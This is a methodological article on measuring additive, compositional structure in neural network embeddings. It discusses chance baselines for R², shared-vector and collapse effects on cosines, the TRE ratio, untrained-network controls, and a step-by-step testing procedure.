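According to the proposition, the component vectors of different attributes should also be perpendicular. To test this, Uselis and colleagues centred the vectors of each attribute and averaged the absolute cosine between vectors from different attributes. They used the original embeddings, without projection or whitening. The average would be 0 if every such pair were perpendicular. It was 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained encoders and 0.32 for the random network.

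These values are low, but the component vectors of different attributes still overlap more than random directions would, which in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03. The random network's value may be high only because all its embeddings vary along a few directions, which the component vectors then have to share. In that case, training could lower the cosine by spreading the embeddings out, without specifically separating the attributes.

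Results are similar on ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each described by an adjective and a noun. In one CLIP model, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 between nouns and adjectives, 0.10 between different nouns and 0.14 between different adjectives. Most component vectors were nearly perpendicular, whether or not they belonged to the same attribute.

On the three main data sets, the average absolute cosine within an attribute was much higher, at 0.53 to 0.55. Centring causes part of this gap. If an attribute has two values, their centred vectors point in opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is always 1. With three evenly spread values, it is 0.5. Several attributes in these data sets have only two or three values, so comparing the results with those of the random network is more informative than comparing cosines within and between attributes.

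The 2025 experiment had used a weaker measure, the average of the signed cosines, which fell below 0.1 when networks were trained on most combinations. Positive and negative cosines cancel in this average. If the component vectors are centred and have equal length, they cancel completely whatever the angles are, so a low average doesn't show that the vectors are perpendicular.

### What manipulating the data shows, and what comparing models shows

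In the 2026 study, Uselis and colleagues also compared the pretrained encoders' additivity with their generalisation. They trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three data sets, encoders with higher R² tended to have more accurate probes. The pattern held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum.

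This comparison is observational, and the encoders differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve additivity and accuracy separately. The two scores also depend on the same probes, because the probes determine the directions that projection keeps. For a given encoder, R² rose when the probes were trained on more combinations, even though the embeddings did not change. Badly trained probes could therefore lower both scores.

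A further test used CLIP-type models' own caption embeddings instead of trained probes. More additive encoders were again more accurate, on both PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO. Probe training alone is therefore unlikely to produce the correlation, but better encoders could still score higher on additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, Uselis and colleagues chose the training combinations themselves and kept the network design the same. The experiment therefore shows that training on more diverse combinations causes both higher R² and better generalisation, though diversity could improve each through a different mechanism.

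Their tests of pretrained encoders show that one such route exists. The encoders were frozen, so training the probes on more combinations did not change the embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on unseen combinations of abstract shapes, by the share of combinations used to train the probes.

| Encoder | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
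| ResNet-50 (DINO) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ViT-Large (DINO) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ViT-Large (CLIP) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points without any change in the embeddings. Small neural networks used as probes gained more, reaching 0.95 on the DINO ViT-Large. Diverse training data can therefore improve generalisation by changing only the readout.

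Testing whether additivity itself helps would require changing it while keeping the training combinations fixed. For example, one could train some networks with a penalty on the residuals and others without it. If the penalised networks did better on unseen combinations, the diversity of the data could not explain the difference.

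## How high a score chance can produce

The R² values of 0.4 to 0.6 for image encoders came from grids with tens of thousands of combinations. On the grid of film viewers, with two genders and seven age groups, an R² of 0.5 would not be evidence of additive structure, because random vectors score 0.54 there on average. To compare the methods, we need to know what score each would give for embeddings with no additive structure.

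### R² on pure noise

Suppose that the embeddings of $N$ combinations are noise, unrelated to the attributes. Once we subtract their mean, each coordinate is a list of $N$ numbers that sum to zero, and such a list can vary in $N-1$ independent directions. For an attribute with $n$ values, the additive model can choose $n-1$ differences freely, which statisticians call contrasts. With $p$ contrasts in total, the fit reproduces whatever lies in $p$ of the $N-1$ directions and nothing in the rest. Noise favours no direction, so each holds an equal share of the variance on average:

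$$E[R^2]=\frac{p}{N-1}.$$

| Grid | Combinations, $N$ | Contrasts, $p$ | Expected R² under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pictures (2 × 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Film viewers (2 × 7) | 14 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Ten colours, ten shapes | 100 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Sentences (10 × 10 × 10) | 1,000 | 27 | 0.03 |
| dSprites | 180,000 | 43 | 0.0002 |

The formula gives the exact average R² over all possible shuffles of the labels, whatever the embeddings look like. The four pictures from the first example have only three distinct matchings of embeddings to descriptions, with R² values of 0.96, 0.67 and 0.37. Their average is 0.67, which matches the table. The correct matching gives 0.96, which is much less impressive when chance gives 0.67 on average than it would be if chance gave 0.

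The score from a single noise sample can be above or below the average. For the film viewers, whose embeddings have 50 coordinates, the standard deviation of this score would be about 0.03 if the coordinates were independent and had equal variance. Real coordinates are usually correlated, which widens the spread. On dSprites, chance contributes almost nothing to the score, so noise can't explain even the lowest R² that Uselis and colleagues measured for a network with random weights, 0.12.

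### What holding out combinations changes

Leaving a combination out removes this gain, because its noise is then independent of everything in the fit, and no rule can predict it better than the mean of the other combinations does. The additive model does worse than that mean, because its prediction carries over noise from the cells it was fitted to. On a complete grid, if we leave out one combination at a time and measure R² against the mean of the others, noise gives about

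$$-\frac{p}{N-1-p}.$$

This is −1.17 for the film viewers and −0.22 for ten colours and ten shapes. For the four pictures, the held-out R² is 0.67 for the correct matching and averages −2 over all matchings. A positive held-out R² is therefore evidence of some additive structure even on a small grid, although it can still occur by chance on a very small one.

We have to hold out every example of a combination. If we hold out one red square but keep 99 others in the fit, anything peculiar to red squares still influences the component vectors. Holding out combinations also doesn't correct for a large vector that all the embeddings share, since the remaining combinations contain it too.

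### A shared vector raises the cosine

Suppose each embedding is the sum of a vector of length 3 that all embeddings share and a vector of length 1 that is unique to it. Suppose also that all these vectors are perpendicular to each other, as random directions nearly are in a space with many dimensions. The dot product of two embeddings is then $3^2=9$, and each has a squared length of $9+1=10$, so their cosine is $9/10=0.9$ even though the inputs are unrelated.

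A prediction that ignores the attributes, such as the mean embedding, can score even higher. The mean of many such embeddings is almost exactly the common vector, and its cosine with any one of them is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. In general, if all embeddings have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of $s$, their mean has an average cosine of about $\sqrt{s}$ with them. The average cosine of random pairs is therefore too low a baseline. If it were 0.5 for compounds, a method could score 0.71 without using the words at all. The error ratio of Liu and Neubig avoids this problem because the mean vector is as far from the right phrase as from a random one, so its ratio is 1.

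Skip-gram vectors have a large common part. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia and compared 400 words of varied frequency with their mean vector. Every word vector had a large positive dot product with the mean, so the vectors lay in a cone around it, and the output vectors pointed almost the opposite way. GloVe vectors did not form a cone like this, so the cause had to be specific to skip-gram's training method.

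Mimno and Thompson traced the part that the vectors have in common to negative sampling. Early in training all dot products are close to zero, so each randomly drawn word pushes the input and output vectors apart about as hard as a real neighbour pulls them together. With five random words per neighbour, pushing outweighs pulling five to one. They varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, training ten times at each setting, and the average dot product with the mean vector rose as the number increased. This common part had little to do with meaning. Subtracting it changed the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

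Newer models have the same property to very different degrees. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines between the input embeddings of almost every model it covered. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), the median cosine between arbitrary pairs of transportation papers was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean, removed the direction with the largest variance and rescaled the coordinates. They attribute the drop to removing that direction, but subtracting the mean was probably enough, because centred vectors sum to zero, so their dot products average almost exactly zero.

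The most extreme case comes from Mamba, a language model that updates a running state instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on subjects such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics. Their final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, while the averages of the model's token outputs had a cosine of 0.453. In terms of the example above, the common vector would be about 100 times as long as the individual parts in the final states, and slightly shorter than the individual parts in the averaged outputs. So cosines can fail to be comparable even between two kinds of vector from the same model. Among six language models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that the effect was about 60 times as strong in GPT-OSS-120B as in the model with the next strongest effect, and it subtracted the mean before taking any cosines.

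*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick checks for a common vector. One is the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings:

$$\frac{\big\|\frac1M\sum_i u_i\big\|}{\frac1M\sum_i\|u_i\|}.$$

The ratio is close to 1 if a common vector dominates the embeddings and close to 0 if they point evenly in all directions. If all the embeddings have the same length, the ratio equals their average cosine with the mean vector, which is the score an additive model has to beat.

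Neither check shows whether the variance around the mean is spread evenly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures this with IsoScore, which doesn't change when all vectors shift by the same amount. Uneven variance matters here because a few directions with large variance can inflate R² even after centring, whereas a common vector inflates the cosine but not R². A narrow cone distorts the measurement, but subtracting the mean corrects this. The cone isn't necessarily a fault in the model, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work suggesting that it may reflect a reduction in dimensions that helps models generalise.

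### Shrinking and collapse

A different weakness of raw distances is that they fall whenever the embeddings move closer together. The table shows four measures for a prediction that is always the mean vector. The first row uses the embeddings from the example, which have a common part of length 3 and individual parts of length 1.

| Embeddings | Squared error | Relative error | Cosine | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
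| As in the example | 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All vectors ten times shorter | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Only the individual parts ten times shorter | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0 |

Dividing the error by the length of the embeddings corrects for shrinkage of the embeddings as a whole. But if only the parts that differ between embeddings shrink, the embeddings collapse towards a single point, and relative error and cosine improve along with squared error. Only R² stays at 0, because it divides the squared error by the embeddings' spread around their mean.

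Collapse can happen during training, between layers or between models, so a falling error is weak evidence that embeddings have become more additive. Collapse also makes TRE zero for agents that always send the same message. R² is undefined in that case because the residuals and the spread are both zero. Just short of full collapse, R² can be high because of tiny but regular differences that no later layer uses. The size of the spread is therefore worth reporting too.

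### What each baseline rules out

| Method | Baseline | Explanation it rules out | Explanation still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analogy test | None | None | The answer lies near a question word |
| Offset consistency (Fournier and colleagues) | Second words shuffled within a relation | The two groups of words lie in different regions | The true pairs also share some other property |
| Concept directions (Park and colleagues) | Random word pairs | All word pairs share a direction | The two groups of words lie in different regions |
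| TRE (Andreas) | None | None | Nearly constant vectors, or a very flexible fit |
| TRE ratio | Random attributes | Any attributes would fit these vectors | The random table is easier or harder to fit than the real one |
| Phrase rules (Liu and Neubig) | Random phrases | A large shared vector | One part contains most of the phrase |
| Sentence encoders (McCoy and colleagues), A-TRE (Chen and colleagues) | Random vectors | The number of fitted parameters | A large shared vector |
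| Sound labels (Xue and colleagues) | Shuffled labels and label overlap | A shared vector, or similar neighbouring combinations | Structure already in the recordings |
| Leave-one-out test (Guo and colleagues) | Shuffled labels | A shared vector, or the number of parameters | An unlisted attribute, such as the topic |
| Image encoders (Uselis and colleagues) | Untrained network | Structure from the pictures and network design | Differences in the quality of the probes |

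Random vectors are the weakest baseline in the table because they lack all the structure of real embeddings, including the part that real embeddings have in common. Shuffled labels are a stricter baseline because they leave the embeddings and the attribute matrix intact and break only the link between them. But an untrained network can score above this baseline too, as BERT's retrieval scores before training showed. A score above the shuffled baseline is therefore evidence that embeddings depend on the attributes, but a comparison with an untrained network is needed to measure how much of that dependence is due to training.

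*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using untrained networks as a baseline. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper compares linear probes trained on real models with probes trained on 100 randomised copies of each. Probes on every layer of BERT recognised the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

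A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained input embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. They still gave about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights, so most of the score did not depend on what those layers had learned. Randomising the input embeddings as well would have measured the contribution of training as a whole. These are probing experiments and do not test sums, but the results for untrained networks in earlier sections suggest that additive fits have the same problem.

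Random rotations of the embeddings, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists as a possible baseline, are useless for testing additivity. A rotation turns every sum of component vectors into another sum and preserves all lengths and angles, so least squares would give exactly the same R², cosine and retrieval accuracy. Partly trained copies of a model are more helpful because they show when the structure appears during training.

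### The TRE ratio

Tristan Sylvain, Linda Petrini and Devon Hjelm introduced the TRE ratio in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*. The task was to name classes, such as bird species, that an image network had never seen, using a list of each class's attributes. They noted that some embeddings are easier to decompose than others whatever the attributes are. Their example is the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild pictures and whose training pushes its embeddings towards a normal distribution. To correct for this, they divided one error by another:

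$$\text{TRE ratio}=\frac{\text{TRE with the real attributes}}{\text{TRE with random attributes}}.$$

The random attributes are a table of random zeros and ones. For both the real and the random attributes, the model adds one fitted vector per attribute, and the error is the cosine distance. A ratio of 1 means the real attributes do no better than random ones, and a lower ratio is better.

The experiments used seven kinds of network, with six versions of each, trained on pictures of birds (CUB), animals (AwA2) and scenes (SUN). The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the six versions for four of these kinds. Deep InfoMax learns to match small patches of a picture with the whole picture, and its class-matching variant matches patches with other pictures of the same class.

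| Training method | Birds | Animals | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 0.737–0.807 | 0.873–0.913 | 0.794–0.850 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.042–1.111 | 1.292–1.681 | 1.002–1.040 |
| Deep InfoMax | 0.725–0.875 | 1.062–1.264 | 0.977–1.156 |
| Deep InfoMax, class-matching | 0.624–0.752 | 0.887–1.155 | 0.755–0.956 |

Across all 126 networks, the ratio ranged from 0.624 to 1.681. Even in the best case, the real attributes left 62% of the error that random attributes left. Without the correction, we could not tell whether a low TRE had anything to do with the attributes.

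The ratios above 1 are puzzling, because uninformative attributes should give a ratio of about 1. One possible reason is that the real and random tables differ in more than their meaning. Real attributes tend to occur together, so they offer fewer independent ways to fit the embeddings than a random table of the same size. If about half the random entries are ones, every class in the random table also has a similar number of attributes, so the sums can easily reproduce a vector that all the embeddings share. Shuffling the rows of the real table among the classes would avoid both differences.

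Random attributes can also fit the embeddings well when there are more attributes than training classes, as in the bird data (312 attributes for 150 classes) and the animal data (85 for 40). If each class has its own random row, random attributes can reproduce the average embedding of every training class exactly. The comparison with random attributes is then informative only for classes outside the fit, but the paper's definition averages the error over the whole data set. The scene data avoid this problem because they have only 102 attributes for 645 training classes.

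Networks with lower ratios were better at naming unseen classes, with correlations of −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. Sylvain and his co-authors suggest that the relation is weaker for scenes because the scene attributes describe single pictures and were averaged over classes. The correlation for birds comes largely from a gap between two groups. Networks trained to rebuild pictures all had ratios of at least 0.97 and accuracies below 16%, while all the others had ratios below 0.92 and accuracies above 23%. Within the more accurate group, the published ratios and accuracies are much more weakly related. The paper also gives only one ratio per network, with no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether a difference of a few hundredths would persist with a new random table or a new training run.

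### Errors that remain

Comparing a score with a good baseline does not reveal every error. If two attributes usually occur together, the fit cannot separate their vectors reliably. When two yes-or-no attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each fitted offset is about five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.3$). The sums may still be accurate for combinations that are common in the data, even when the individual vectors are far off.

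Leaving an attribute out shifts the fitted vectors systematically. If 80% of the red pictures and 30% of the blue ones show large objects, and the attribute matrix doesn't record size, the fitted offset from blue to red includes half of the offset from small to large. Testing on held-out combinations won't reveal this if size and colour are related in the same way there. A restricted shuffle can help when we suspect a particular attribute. For example, if we exchange labels only between sentences on the same topic, each embedding keeps a label with the right topic, so topic can't explain any advantage of the correct labels. The shuffles of Fournier and colleagues work this way, keeping countries in the country position and capitals in the capital position.

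Gradient descent may also stop before it reaches the best fit. This makes embeddings look less additive than they are, and it can distort comparisons if some fits converge more slowly than others. In the TRE ratio, a poor fit to the random attributes would make the real ones look better. With squared distance, least squares avoids this problem by giving the exact minimum. With other distances, we can start from several random points and check that the result at least beats trivial solutions, such as setting every vector to zero. The fit for one of the two artificial languages that Andreas presents fails this check.

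Trying several role schemes raises the chance of a lucky result. If six independent schemes are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, at least one passes 26% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this by correlating many directions in a randomised BERT's activations with the sentiment of 300 reviews. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as expected from so many tests. The remedy is to repeat the whole search after every shuffle and compare the best real score with the best shuffled ones. Luck can't explain McCoy and colleagues' results on digits, where the right scheme often won by a wide margin. But two schemes can also fit equally well for reasons other than luck, as left-to-right and bidirectional roles do. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

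Many comparisons also use only one trained copy of each model. A hundred shuffles or untrained networks can show that this copy differs from chance, but not that retraining from a different random start would give the same result. The layers of one network and the stages of one training run don't count as repetitions, because they all depend on the same random start.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. On dSprites, an R² of 0.01 would be more than a hundred standard deviations above the noise level, yet the additive model would leave 99% of the variance unexplained. A difference expressed in standard deviations of the baseline can mislead in the same way. In the experiment with place names, the last layers of Pythia scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised copies, though the paper describes the improvement in R² as slight.

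### A test procedure

The following steps combine these precautions for a plain additive model. With another composition function, steps 2 and 4 need adapting.

1. Write down the attributes, the layer, the error measure and any role schemes before looking at scores. Otherwise the choice that happened to do best will look like a prediction.
2. Count the combinations and the free contrasts, and work out $p/(N-1)$. This shows whether the grid is so small that noise would fit well.
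3. Measure the mean-norm ratio and the spread around the mean. They reveal a shared vector or a collapse, which would make cosines high and distances small.
4. Fit by least squares with a separate term for the mean. This avoids errors from an optimiser that stops early and keeps the shared vector out of the component vectors.
5. Leave out whole combinations, and compute the mean and any whitening from the remaining data only. The component vectors then can't profit from noise in the embeddings they have to predict.
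6. Report held-out R² together with retrieval accuracy and the number of candidates. R² doesn't reward a shared vector, and retrieval shows whether the remaining error is small enough to tell the inputs apart.
7. Shuffle the labels at least several hundred times, within groups if an unlisted attribute might matter, and repeat every choice of scheme or layer in each shuffle. This corrects for luck, for the number of options tried and for the attribute behind the groups.
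8. Run the same test on untrained copies of the network, and on a simple rival such as label overlap or copying one part. The copies show what training adds, and the rival shows whether adding vectors is better than finding a similar input.
9. Repeat the test on several separately trained copies, and report the gap between the real score and each baseline with its range. A single copy may be unusual, and a p-value alone would hide a tiny gap.

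Shuffling takes little computation because it reuses existing embeddings. Untrained copies require only a new pass over the inputs. Training several copies of a large model is often too expensive, and in that case the conclusion should cover only the copy tested.
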